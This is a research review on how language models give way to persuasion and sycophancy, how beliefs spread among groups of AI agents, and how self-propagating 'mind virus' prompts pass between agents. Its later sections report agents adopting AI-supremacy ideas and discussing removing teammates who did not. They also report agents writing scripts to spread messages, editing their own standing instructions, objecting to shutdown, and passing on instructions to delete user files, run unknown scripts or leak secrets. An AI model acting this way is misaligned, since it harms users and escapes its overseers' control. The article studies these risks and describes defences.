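Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the models were trying to please an audience. They told a model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. This doesn't rule out an attempt to please, because both prompts said that only factual correctness would affect the score, which could have reduced any such attempt. A habit of agreement learned from human ratings might also persist when the user won't see the answer.

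Opus 5 followed the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also followed apparently reliable sources much less often (27% against 98%), and the difference remained when the sources were right. Instructions that made a model less sycophantic also made it less likely to follow these sources.

In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed to sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer correct suggestions from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original search with different examples. Sycophancy and accepting correct suggestions therefore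 depend on some of the same weights, but not all, so it may be possible to train a model to be less sycophantic and still accept correct suggestions.

### Playing along

Role-play is the hardest of the three causes to rule out. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, pressed models to accept five falsehoods, including that the Earth is flat and that 2 + 2 = 5. Their scripts contained no evidence for these claims, only appeals to trust and friendship or arguments that a model cannot really know anything because it has only its training data. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026.

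All the earlier models eventually gave way, typically within three to eight turns. Some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, rejected the appeals to friendship and pointed out the flaws in the arguments. But Sokol and colleagues still found a series of messages that worked on each model, usually one that started with doubts about knowledge in general.

The test is strict. The researchers ran each 20-turn script five times, and a single lapse in any run counted. Suspending judgement also counted as a lapse. A model that lapsed at random in 2% of its replies would have an 87% chance of lapsing at least once in 100 replies. The result therefore shows that models can abandon these facts, but not how often they do.

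Some of the transcripts also read like fiction. After a user asked it to "lean on me", GPT-4o agreed that the Earth is flat and described a sun "circling like a lamp across the ceiling of a vast room". The researchers discouraged hypothetical answers and excluded replies that the model had marked as pretence, but they acknowledge that a model can role-play without marking it. A practical task later in the same conversation would help to distinguish role-play from a change of mind. For example, if the model then plans a flight from Santiago to Sydney across the South Pacific, it is still relying on a round Earth.

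### Which appeals work

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, rebuilt the test by Xu and colleagues with 1,236 yes-or-no questions and six older or smaller models. GPT-4o wrote the misleading messages. After each message, the researchers asked the model the question again separately and kept its answer out of the conversation, so that a polite reply would not count as a change of mind.

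Some models were much easier to mislead than others. Four messages failed to mislead GPT-4o-mini on 84% of general knowledge questions, but failed to mislead Llama 3.2 3B on only 4%. Models were most easily misled on medical questions, perhaps because they had less medical knowledge to begin with. On average, the messages failed on 18% of medical questions, compared with 43.5% of general knowledge questions.

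No tactic worked on every model. Presenting the speaker as a supervisor made Llama 3.3 70B easier to mislead on general knowledge, lowering its score from 45% to 32%, but made Mistral 7B harder to mislead, raising its score from 9% to 27%. Adding statistics also had opposite effects on different models. Some of the statistics contradicted each other, which may have made the messages less convincing.

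Emotional appeals seem weak on factual questions. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. One small model, Qwen-VL-2.5-3B, answered every question correctly before any persuasion. After one misleading message, its accuracy fell to 19% if the message used logic, 21% if it used repetition and 26% if it claimed credibility, but only to 56% if it appealed to emotion.

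Moral questions are different. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models talk for ten rounds, with one trying to persuade the other. The models discussed 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that some models refuse and others accept, so persuasion can also weaken a refusal. The table shows how often the second model changed its stated position.

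| Appeal | GPT-5 | Claude 4 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 72.7% | 27.2% | 37.8% | 24.4% |
| Empathy | 65.7% | 29.3% | 38.3% | 24.4% |
| Support from high-status people | 64.4% | 15.1% | 42.2% | 24.4% |
| What others think or expect | 62.9% | 22.4% | 41.1% | 23.9% |
| Shared values | 60.8% | 22.8% | 41.7% | 22.8% |

Here appeals to empathy worked about as well as appeals to facts, which makes sense if another person's point of view is relevant to a moral choice. How often answers changed depended far more on the model than on the type of appeal. The researchers chose questions on which models often disagree, so these rates apply only to disputed questions. A model with no firm answer may also change its response when someone simply repeats the question.

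### Opinions and actions

Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing one tool over another implied a position. After ten rounds of factual persuasion, GPT-5 had changed its stated opinion in 73% of cases but its action in only 43%. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its action more often (38%) than its opinion (27%). Opinions mostly changed in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A short test that measures only opinions could therefore miss much of the effect on an agent that works for hours.

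These totals do not show whether opinions and actions changed on the same questions. For GPT-5, both may have changed in as few as 16% of cases. By the behavioural standard, a model has adopted a new belief only when both change, so the rate of belief change could be much lower than the headline figures.

Models also changed their answers when nobody was trying to persuade them. After reading up to 80,000 words by political writers and historical figures, Grok 4 changed its position on 27% of political questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%. When the models did their own web research, the changes were smaller (1.7% to 10.8%), partly because the research software kept only short excerpts and summaries.

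In a smaller test with selected conservative books, Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of cases even after the researchers had removed the 200 sentences closest to each topic. When it read only the ten closest sentences, it changed its answer in 77% of cases. Apparently, the general slant of a text can be enough to change the model's answer, without any argument about the question itself. This looks more like picking up a point of view than weighing evidence, although nobody had asked the model to play a role.

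### Training models to accept good corrections

Many tests of persuasion start with questions that a model gets right and count how often it gives in. A model that never changes its mind gets the best possible score. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and someone then challenges every answer, arguing for the correct answer if the model got it wrong and for an incorrect one otherwise. If the model never changes its mind, it stays at 70%. If it resists 90% of the bad arguments and accepts 80% of the good ones, it ends at 87% (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8), but scores worse on these tests.

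The measure used by Huang and colleagues has a related problem. It is 100% minus the share of all questions that the model first answered correctly and then got wrong, so a model that was wrong about everything from the start would score 100%.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models to do both. They had two small models discuss trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn, which produced a tree of conversations. Each reply earned a point if its answer was correct, and also received the points of all the replies that followed from it. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternative replies, using equal numbers of examples where the better reply was to hold firm and where it was to give way.

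For comparison, they trained other copies on only one kind of example. The table shows how often versions of Llama 3.1 70B ended with the right answer.

| Extra training | Started right, heard a wrong answer | Started wrong, heard the right answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

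Testing only for resistance would have made the wrong model look best. On the misinformation test by Xu and colleagues, the original model adopted the false answer 61% of the time, the balanced model 23%, and the model trained only to resist 15%. When the models were asked "Are you sure?", the original model's accuracy fell from 73% to 40%, while the balanced model's stayed at 73%. The resist-only model's accuracy also hardly changed, but this was misleading because its accuracy was only 44% to begin with. In some training runs, it had learned to refuse to answer at all.

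Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict about 96% of the time whether a smaller balanced model would change its answer, using the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident either speaker sounded made no significant difference. Relying on plausibility is a good defence against confident but unsupported claims, but it may also lead a model to reject a true report of a surprising event that happened after its training, however good the source is, because the event will look improbable to it.

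The right balance also depends on who is talking to the model. The tests used equal numbers of good and bad arguments, but real conversations may have a different mix. A chatbot that helps pharmacists check prescriptions should probably accept corrections more readily than one that answers anonymous questions about vaccines.

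## How opinions spread in groups of AI agents

When agents work in a group, each may read the same claim from several others. How far the claim spreads depends partly on how many endorsements it takes to convince one agent. Researchers can measure this by varying the number of endorsements in an agent's prompt. It is harder to tell whether agents that agree have influenced one another, because copies of one model often give the same answer without communicating.

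### One endorser or several

In a simple contagion, one contact can be enough to pass on an idea, as with a cold. In a complex contagion, an agent adopts the idea only after several contacts endorse it. The two spread best on different kinds of networks.

In a simple example, twelve agents are arranged in a circle and numbered like the hours on a clock. In one network, each agent is linked to the two nearest agents on each side. In the other, each agent also has four links, but to the agents one and five places away in each direction. Agents 1 and 2 start out believing an idea. In every round, the other agents adopt the idea if enough of their contacts already believe it.

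| Believing contacts needed | Links to the nearest two on each side | Links one and five places away |
|---|---|---|
| One | All 12 believe after three rounds | All 12 believe after two rounds |
| Two | All 12 believe after five rounds | Only agents 1 and 2 ever believe |

In the first network, agents 1 and 2 are both linked to agents 3 and 12, so 3 and 12 adopt the idea even if they need two endorsers. Agent 4 then has two believing contacts, 2 and 3, and the idea continues around the circle. In the second network, agents 1 and 2 share no contacts, so no other agent ever sees two believers. The first network is more clustered, meaning that an agent's contacts tend to be linked to one another. The spread also depends on which agents believe first, since agents 1 and 3 share contacts in the second network, and the idea would reach everyone if it started with them.

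By the same reasoning, a simple contagion can spread between two teams of agents through a single link. According to *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025), a complex contagion needs a wide bridge, meaning enough links for an agent in the other team to receive several endorsements.

### Reading a threshold from a model's scores

To find out which kind of contagion language models show, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, told a model that some number of its ten peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston. The model had to answer ADOPT or DECLINE. Instead of collecting many answers, they read the scores that the model gave to the first token of each word. If the scores are a for ADOPT and d for DECLINE, the probability of adoption is

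1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 for ADOPT gives 88%. Repeating the question with zero to ten endorsers produces a curve, and the adoption threshold is the number of endorsers at which it crosses 50%.

Acceptance followed an S-shaped curve as the number of endorsers rose, as one would expect in a complex contagion. The first endorsers made little difference, and then a few more changed the model's answer. Qwen2.5-3B needed 3 expert endorsers to accept a plausible claim, but 9.4 endorsers known for spreading rumours (interpolated between the results for nine and ten). Less plausible claims needed more support. For Mistral-7B, the threshold was 2.1 endorsers for a claimed temperature of 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C.

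The instructions may explain part of the shape. The standard prompt included the line "If enough trusted peers accept a claim, you tend to accept it too", which nearly prescribes a threshold. When the prompt instead described a trusting, socially attuned person, Qwen adopted claims after one endorsement, as in a simple contagion. When it described a sceptic, Qwen never adopted them. The threshold therefore depends on both the model and its instructions.

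Banerjee and Moghaddas argue that plausibility, source and personality all act through one quantity, how well the claim coheres with what the agent already accepts. Their main evidence is that one pattern accounts for 98% of the variation in thresholds after they subtract each claim's average. But three separate influences that simply added together would give 100% on this test, so the result does not show that the model combines them into one quantity.

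The number of accounts that have shared a post can also affect whether an agent shares it, even when the proportion is the same. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model whether it would share a political post, varying how many accounts it followed and how many of them had shared the post. The model shared the post at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 accounts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. The content mattered most when the agent followed few accounts. If one of three had shared a post saying that everybody should have the right to own a gun, the model shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for posts about migration and the police. The same model can therefore spread some messages almost as a simple contagion, where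 one exposure is enough, and others as a complex contagion, where several are needed.

### From one agent to a network

Banerjee and Moghaddas next placed 30 copies of Qwen on networks with an average of six contacts each and made about an eighth of them believe a claim. The claim reached an average of 67% of agents on clustered networks and 43% on random ones with the same number of links. The gap was smaller for Mistral (83% versus 65%) and for claims about commuting times (62% versus 48%).

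They had chosen a claim near the tipping point, where the shape of the network should matter most. In a related test, the same claim near that point convinced most of the group in some runs and few agents in others, so few individual runs may have been close to the 67% average. The simulation also asked undecided agents again at each of 15 steps, even if none of their contacts had changed their minds. A 5% chance of adopting at each step becomes a 54% chance over 15 steps (1 − 0.95¹⁵), so a claim can spread well below the adoption threshold.

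Baumann and Starnini asked an agent about a post again only when another of its contacts had shared it. Their measurements of single agents then predicted fairly well how far posts would spread among 1,000 agents, but only when the predictions accounted for how many contacts each agent had. Predictions that used an average response instead usually overestimated how easily posts would take off.

A consensus can also outlast its cause. Banerjee and Moghaddas had some agents in a group believe a claim permanently. They gradually raised the share of these agents to 40%, then lowered it to zero. Once the whole group believed the claim, it continued to believe it even with none of these agents left. The gap between the pressure needed to establish a belief and the pressure needed to keep it was widest for the least plausible claim.

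This persistence is less surprising because the prompt told each agent that it already believed the claim and that all ten peers still accepted it. The agents received no new evidence, and the experiment never reached the day of the forecast. The two models were also small, at 3 and 7 billion parameters, and could not check the predictions about weather and traffic. The experiment shows that agreement can sustain itself when nothing challenges it, but it did not test how a group would respond to contrary evidence, such as a temperature reading.

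De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, and found that persistence depends on the model and the topic. They told one agent at a time what all the others thought and asked for its own view. The probability that it chose the first opinion closely followed

½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

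Here m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own preference for the first opinion. (The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1.)

Suppose that β is 2 and everyone holds the second opinion, so m is −1. If h is 0.1, each agent switches to the first opinion about 3% of the time, and the group settles with more than 96% still holding the second. If h is 0.5, about 12% switch at first, which makes others more likely to switch, and the group returns to the first opinion, which the model prefers.

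Adding 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents reversed the group's view on gender self-identification, and the new view remained after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

### Specialists, roles and networks

All these groups consisted of copies of one model. Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) tested groups of different models in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, using a simulator called CoevolveSim. In each of 2,560 simulations, they put 48 agents on a network and gave them one of 20 claims about what a drug treats, some true and some false. For ten rounds, each agent saw how many of its neighbours agreed, disagreed or were unsure, then gave its own view. The agents used up to 15 versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, one a generalist and the rest trained further on subjects such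 as medicine, chemistry or computer security.

Giving generalist agents random roles, such as physician or mathematician, roughly doubled how much their beliefs moved each round. But the beliefs mostly moved back and forth, and agreement hardly changed. With specialists in the group, the share of agents holding the most common view rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. Matching an agent's role to its training made no detectable difference.

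Groups with specialists began with about 70% agreement and never reached the level of generalists in random roles. Identical generalists agreed completely from the start, so their agreement could not rise. These results therefore do not show that specialists make a group agree more. Different training produced real disagreement, and discussion removed part of it. The measure also counts agreement on a false claim the same as agreement on a true one.

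In CoevolveSim, the shape of the network had only a small effect on agreement, which rose slightly more on random networks than on those designed to be more clustered. This does not contradict Banerjee and Moghaddas's results, because they tested how a single claim spread from a few believers into an undecided group, while every agent in CoevolveSim began with its own view.

### Conventions and committed minorities

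Some shared practices have no right answer, and agents adopt them to match one another. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied such practices with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. In each game, two agents from a group of 24 each picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five games. The prompt did not mention a larger group, yet whole groups settled on one letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models.

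Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents started with no preference. Given only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 chose each about half the time in its first game. The bias appeared after agents had failed to match. An agent that had failed with M and then Q chose M next 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then M chose Q next only 45% of the time. Differences like this pushed groups towards M, and testing a single agent with no history would not reveal them.

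The researchers then added agents that always played the losing letter. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and which letter the group had adopted. An earlier experiment with people found a tipping point of 25%.

The position of these committed agents also matters. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents using response probabilities taken from four models. On their most unequal network, the median share of committed agents needed was 3% when those agents had the most contacts, 16% when their positions were random and 35% when they had the fewest contacts. An attacker who controls a few well-connected agents could therefore be more dangerous than one who controls many ordinary ones.

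These numbers apply to conventions. Agents in the naming game do well by copying their partners, but copying a false claim about a drug is a mistake, so the same model could have a much higher tipping point for factual claims.

### Influence or a shared default?

Suppose that 30 copies of a model begin a discussion with different assigned opinions and end it in agreement. They may have persuaded one another, or each may have drifted back to the answer it would have given alone. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, separated these effects statistically in conversations between two agents. In simplified form, their model is

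change in opinion = a × (other's opinion − own opinion) + b × (default − own opinion)

Suppose two agents have opinions of +2 and −2 on a scale from −2 to +2, the default opinion is +1, and the pull towards it, b, is 0.4. Even if the agents don't influence each other (a = 0), they move to +1.6 and −0.8 in one round, and the gap between them shrinks from 4 to 2.4. If a is 0.1, it shrinks to 1.6. Someone who saw only the smaller gap would attribute all of the change to the conversation, although the default caused most of it. In most of the six models tested, the default influenced agents more strongly than the other agent did.

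A more direct method is to run the same agents without contact. Liu (2026), in *The Contagion Tensor*, measures how far agents' answers are from an even spread over a set of categories, then divides the average for a connected group by the average for isolated agents. A ratio of 1 means that contact made no measurable difference, and a higher ratio can suggest contagion. In Liu's simulator, groups that processed images scored 1.40 on average, but contact could not have caused this high ratio. The simulator contained a module that altered the answers of any agent given an image. Even isolated agents scored about 1.5 with the module on, and the groups' average fell to 0.87 when it was off.

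Liu also tested real models. Text-only groups with identical prompts had ratios of 1.00 and 1.03 with DeepSeek-Chat and 1.02 with GPT-4o-mini. This is weak evidence that text does not spread opinions, because the agents did not persuade one another in words. Instead, software periodically moved each agent's distribution of answers 30% of the way towards the group average. When the agents had different personalities, the ratio fell to 0.88, but averaging different distributions brings them closer to an even spread by arithmetic alone.

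Liu's score of 1.72 for GPT-4o-mini agents with images combines the effect of images with that of contact between agents, because the baseline was isolated agents that read text. Liu treats the score as a real effect, but it needs a comparison with isolated agents looking at the same images, the control that exposed the problem in the simulator. Liu reports that only 5 of 11 planned conditions have been tested on real models, so the method is more useful than the numbers so far.

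A good control removes only the contact between agents and keeps the model, instructions, documents and number of rounds the same. Planting a claim that the model rarely produces by itself in randomly chosen groups also helps. By this standard, Banerjee and Moghaddas have evidence of influence, because their agents did not adopt the claim when no peer endorsed it. However, the agents were influenced by a sentence reporting how many peers endorsed the claim, not by an argument from another agent.

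Outside the laboratory, researchers have studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that commenting on a post did not make an agent's later posts more similar to that post. *MoltNet* (2026) found that hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in later replies. Both findings can be true if agents respond to the thread in their context but keep little of it afterwards. A divisive topic could also make both early posts and later replies hostile, even if the early posts did not influence the replies.

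Shared instructions can produce agreement too. *Form Without Function* (2026) compared behaviour on Moltbook before and after the platform changed its instructions to agents. Posting and voting habits changed overnight, which suggests the old instructions had caused them. The flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed, so they probably came from the models.

### Counting origins instead of endorsers

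Clustering helps a complex contagion spread by giving an agent several endorsers who know one another, but those endorsers are likely to have copied one another. In the circle of twelve, agent 3 adopts the claim from agents 1 and 2, and agent 4 then adopts it from agents 2 and 3. By the end, all twelve agents endorse the claim, but all the support comes from the first two. If those two read the same web page, the claim has only one source, and the twelve endorsements should count as one, as in the earlier log-odds example.

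If agents needed two independent origins instead of two endorsers, the claim would stop at agents 1 and 2 if both had relied on the same page, but it would still reach everyone if they had found separate evidence. To apply this rule, agents need a record of where each claim came from and which agents passed it on.

*LaunderBench* (2026) tests whether models can use such a record. In one example, many pages say that Veramoor, an invented place, was founded in 1204, but all lead back to an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. In a matching case, at least two independent first-hand records support the claim. The second case is necessary because a model that distrusted everything would score perfectly on the first. Several models, including some cheap ones, were not fooled.

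Other researchers want to attach the record to the claim. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose that agents store the source and evidence for every change of belief, and that software block changes with weak support. They are concerned about manufactured consensus, in which one operator runs many agents that appear to agree independently. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), each claim carries a record of its source, its evidence, the agents that passed it on and the number of times it was passed on. Software checks that every agent passes on this record unchanged. The check catches lost or altered information, but would miss false information that every agent copies correctly.

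Claims are harder to trace to their sources when agents reword them. An agent may combine two documents with an old memory and state the result in new words. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance methods, describes reliable tracing through such steps as unsolved. A simple fallback is to keep one report from each group that shares a source, but this can discard good evidence, as can telling a model to count each source once.

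Independent checks can help when the record is incomplete. A system can collect each agent's answer before the agents see one another's, which also provides the isolated control that Liu recommends. It can then ask an agent that has not seen the discussion to find first-hand evidence about a disputed claim. Another copy of the same model may still repeat a mistake from training, so a different model or a person with access to the original record would be a better check.

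## Ideas that make agents pass them on

A self-propagating idea, which some researchers call a "mind virus", leads the agents that hold it to pass it to other agents, much as a chain letter gets its readers to send copies to friends. An agent can accept other ideas, such as a false claim, without ever repeating them. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that self-propagating ideas can spread among agents built on commercial models, but that a one-paragraph warning stops nearly all of them.

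### When an idea keeps spreading

Suppose that each agent holding an idea meets c agents that have not heard it, and that each of those adopts it with probability p. On average, each carrier produces p × c new ones, so the number of new carriers grows from round to round only if

p × c > 1

If p is 16%, a carrier with six contacts produces an average of 0.96 new carriers, just too few to sustain the spread, while a carrier with seven produces 1.12, which is enough. An idea that starts with 100 carriers would gain about 66 new carriers in the tenth round with six contacts each, and about 310 with seven.

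These are averages. A single carrier with seven contacts has a 30% chance of convincing none of them (0.84⁷), so even an idea that could grow may die out at the start. Growth slows as agents run out of contacts who have not heard the idea. The formula also assumes simple contagion, in which one contact can be enough to convince an agent.

It also assumes that p stays the same at every step, which is often false. An idea's original wording may convince most agents, while another agent's retelling convinces few. Measuring p only with the original wording can therefore badly overestimate how far the idea will spread.

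### Six agents on one project

In the first of two experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, six agents were placed on a shared coding project for 30 turns each and could send one another private messages. Five of them took tasks from a queue and used the same files. The sixth could only send messages, and had instructions to hold an idea and spread it.

The researchers tested two ideas they considered benign, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems. They also tested two harmful ones, the supremacy of AI over people and the dominance of one country (China, the United States or Germany, in separate versions). A language model wrote many variations of each idea. The researchers tried these on teams of agents, kept the ones that spread best and had the model vary those again, usually for nine generations. The results therefore show how well an idea can spread after deliberate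 selection, but provide little evidence of how often an ordinary remark would spread.

The researchers used each agent's memory file to decide whether it had adopted an idea. At the end of the session, software told each agent that it was about to lose its context and gave it one more turn to write down what mattered. Another model then scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as adoption. Repeating a story about whales earned a 1, while a 3 required the agent to take up the cause itself, for example by proposing ways to protect whales. This test is stricter than counting polite replies, although an agent playing along with a game could still have written such notes.

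The harmful ideas spread less well. Belief in AI supremacy spread among agents built on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Concern for AI welfare spread among agents built on all of these models except DeepSeek, whose agents did not record it in memory, apparently because they used the tools poorly.

Some teams changed what they were working on. A group of Haiku agents wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, though they had no email. Gemini agents that adopted AI supremacy often wrote scripts to preserve or spread the message, but an agent sent commands to the cloud system hosting it in only 1 of 20 trials. Agents holding either harmful idea also commonly discussed converting or removing teammates who had not adopted it, including in conversations between agents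 that had started without it.

Adoption was much lower when the first agent could reach only one teammate, who could then reach the others. That teammate usually adopted the idea, but it spread no further. One likely reason is that the researchers had selected the variations in teams where the first agent could message everyone directly. A variation could be selected there for convincing the agents who first received it, even if they never repeated it.

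### A chain of agents that forget

The second experiment tested repeated transmission. Two agents, each with its own computer, exchanged messages for up to ten turns. Software then erased the conversation, leaving only the files on their computers. Any agent that had adopted the idea went on to meet new agents.

One of the files held the agent's standing instructions. The software loaded this file into the agent's context at the start of every session, and the agent could edit it. The design follows OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal agents.

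Besides ideologies, Papadopoulos and colleagues tested four ideas meant to make agents take an action: leaving an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, secretly tagging code files, deleting a user's files, and running an installation script from an unknown source. After selection, all four spread among both Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash agents. The adoption rate fell slightly at the second step and then stayed roughly level for the rest of the five-step tests. The researchers also tried to create an idea that made agents leak secrets, which had some success with Gemini but failed with Haiku.

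In the chain, Haiku never passed on an openly harmful ideology, but it did pass on the instruction to delete files. The message had presented the deletion as helpful. A model's refusal to spread harmful ideas therefore depends on its ability to recognise the harm.

More capable models were not always more resistant. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Haiku to ideas that asked for an action, although it had rejected AI supremacy in the coding team. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, but less so when its standing instructions were empty. Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put the idea directly into its instructions, it deleted the text and warned the next agent. Gemini and Sonnet both treated a request to copy and pass on a message as suspicious in itself.

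The researchers had selected most of these ideas for their success with Haiku, so a low rate in another model might only mean that the wording did not suit that model. The evidence for Sonnet is better, because selecting variations by testing them on Sonnet itself also failed, even for harmless actions.

### Why the choice of file mattered

For the ideas that asked for an action, the success of the next transmission depended heavily on where an agent had saved the idea.

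| Where the carrier kept the idea | Share of later carriers | New agent adopted it | Carrier failed to pass it on | New agent did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions, placed there by the researchers | First agent only | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Standing instructions, written by the agent | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

An agent always has its standing instructions in its context, but it has to open other files and decide that they matter. Agents that had saved the idea elsewhere usually overlooked or ignored it, so they never raised it with the next agent. When a carrier did try to pass the idea on, it succeeded 71% of the time if the idea was in its standing instructions (55 out of 77) and 55% of the time if it was in another file (17 out of 31). Most of the gap between the overall rates of 55% and 17% therefore comes from carriers that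 did not try.

Under the growth condition, a carrier needs to meet only two new agents for the idea to grow if the idea is in the carrier's standing instructions, but six if it is in another file.

But the agents chose where to save the idea, which may exaggerate the effect of location. An agent with doubts might have written a weaker version of the idea and also kept it out of its instructions. To measure the effect of location alone, researchers would have to put identical text in each place. The idea about AI welfare spread just as well through other files, so the figures don't apply to every ideology.

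Still, the result suggests a simple precaution, which is to stop agents from editing their own standing instructions. A person could approve changes instead.

### The urge to spread outlasts the message

Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested the ideologies from the coding team in the chain. AI supremacy and German dominance failed to convince even the first new agent, and concern for whales stopped spreading after a few steps. The other three lasted all ten steps, but agents at the end showed little of the original ideology.

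The researchers measured this by asking the agents indirect questions. In the test for concern about AI welfare, for example, a user planning to shut down some outdated agents asked for tips. An agent that objected to the shutdown scored higher than one that gave ordinary technical advice.

In several chains, the idea lost its ideology but kept spreading just as well. A case for AI rights became a custom of treating the next agent as a real mind and asking it to do the same. An argument for American dominance became a note about how much agents depend on a certain kind of processor and operating system. The idea of AI supremacy merged with the agents' default instructions to be resourceful, and an agent that carried it late in the chain offered to write some monitoring scripts.

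Part of this pattern follows from selection. Suppose that each retelling has a 20% chance of losing the ideology and, separately, a 20% chance of losing the request to pass the message on. After ten retellings, only about 11% of the chains still running contain the ideology, but all of them contain the request, because a chain that loses it stops. The experiment selected agents in a similar way, since an agent went on to the next step if its files were likely to make it spread any message at all. But new agents also kept adopting the altered message at the same rate, which the setup did not guarantee.

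Agents also changed the ideologies in a particular direction, retelling them in forms that agents were more likely to accept, a tendency called attraction, and mixing in the helpful tone of their default instructions.

The researchers then repeated the selection in the chain itself, keeping variations that both spread and preserved the ideology over two steps. Some of these variations stayed mostly intact for ten steps, and they tended to include a demand to copy at least part of the text exactly. Gemini often replaced its standing instructions with the whole message, while Haiku was less likely to change its instructions and copied the text into additional files. Other variations that had done well over two steps faded in longer chains.

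An idea behaves like one of Dawkins's replicators when agents copy it exactly, but when they retell it freely, each agent rebuilds it, as Sperber describes. The same models did both, depending on the instructions in the message.

### Resonance, consciousness and nodes

Many of the successful ideas used similar language, whatever they were about. They referred to resonance and echoes, presented the agent as a conscious carrier of memories, or described agents as nodes in a network that had to align with one another. This language could have helped the ideas spread, or the model that wrote the variations could have tended to produce it regardless.

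Papadopoulos and colleagues compared the ideas that had spread well with new ones that had not gone through selection. The model wrote some of the new ideas from the original request and others from a version that put less emphasis on persistence and lost memories.

| Theme | New ideas, reworded request | New ideas, original request | Ideas that spread well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance, waves and echoes | 23% | 29% | 22% |
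| Protocols and order | 99% | 85% | 93% |
| Consciousness and persistence | 53% | 96% | 99% |
| Invented technical language | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| Agents as nodes to align | 85% | 86% | 79% |
| A coming unity or convergence | 45% | 50% | 14% |

Most themes were about as common before selection as after it, so they came mainly from the model that wrote the ideas. Most of the other models tested used similar language when asked to write such ideas, though Llama 3.3 rarely did. Themes may still help ideas get selected, but this comparison could miss the effect. Consciousness and persistence already appeared in 96% of the new ideas, so selection could hardly make them more common.

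The researchers therefore removed the themes from successful ideas and tested them again. In the coding team, the plain versions spread less well, especially the harmful ones. Rewriting an idea while keeping some of the themes also made it less effective, though the drop was usually smaller, so part of the loss came from changing a carefully selected text. In the chain, plain versions of the harmful ideologies mostly did worse too, but the plain version of the one about American dominance did better. Removing the themes made little difference overall for ideas that included a request for action.

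A test of the models' internal activity supports the same conclusion. The researchers found a pattern of activity that distinguished themed ideas from plain ones. Adding this pattern to two open models that had been told to hold some belief or interest, such as a love of books, made them more likely to message another agent. But the themed texts may also have urged the agent more strongly to spread the idea, and the pattern could reflect that instead.

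The evidence suggests that the themes help ideas spread somewhat, mainly harmful ones, but are common mostly because models associate them with spreading. Nobody has explained the association. Similar language appears when copies of Claude 4 talk freely to each other, and in chatbot personas that some users carry from one conversation to another.

### Busy agents and warned agents

Agents with no task and empty instructions were the easiest to convince. Giving agents coding tasks reduced the spread, mostly because an agent that had adopted the idea would start its next session, find unfinished work in its files and fail to mention the idea. A detailed personality did not protect agents in this way. One agent playing a pirate adopted the instruction to run an unknown script while staying in character. Telling agents that they were meeting through a social network made them more suspicious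 and substantially reduced adoption.

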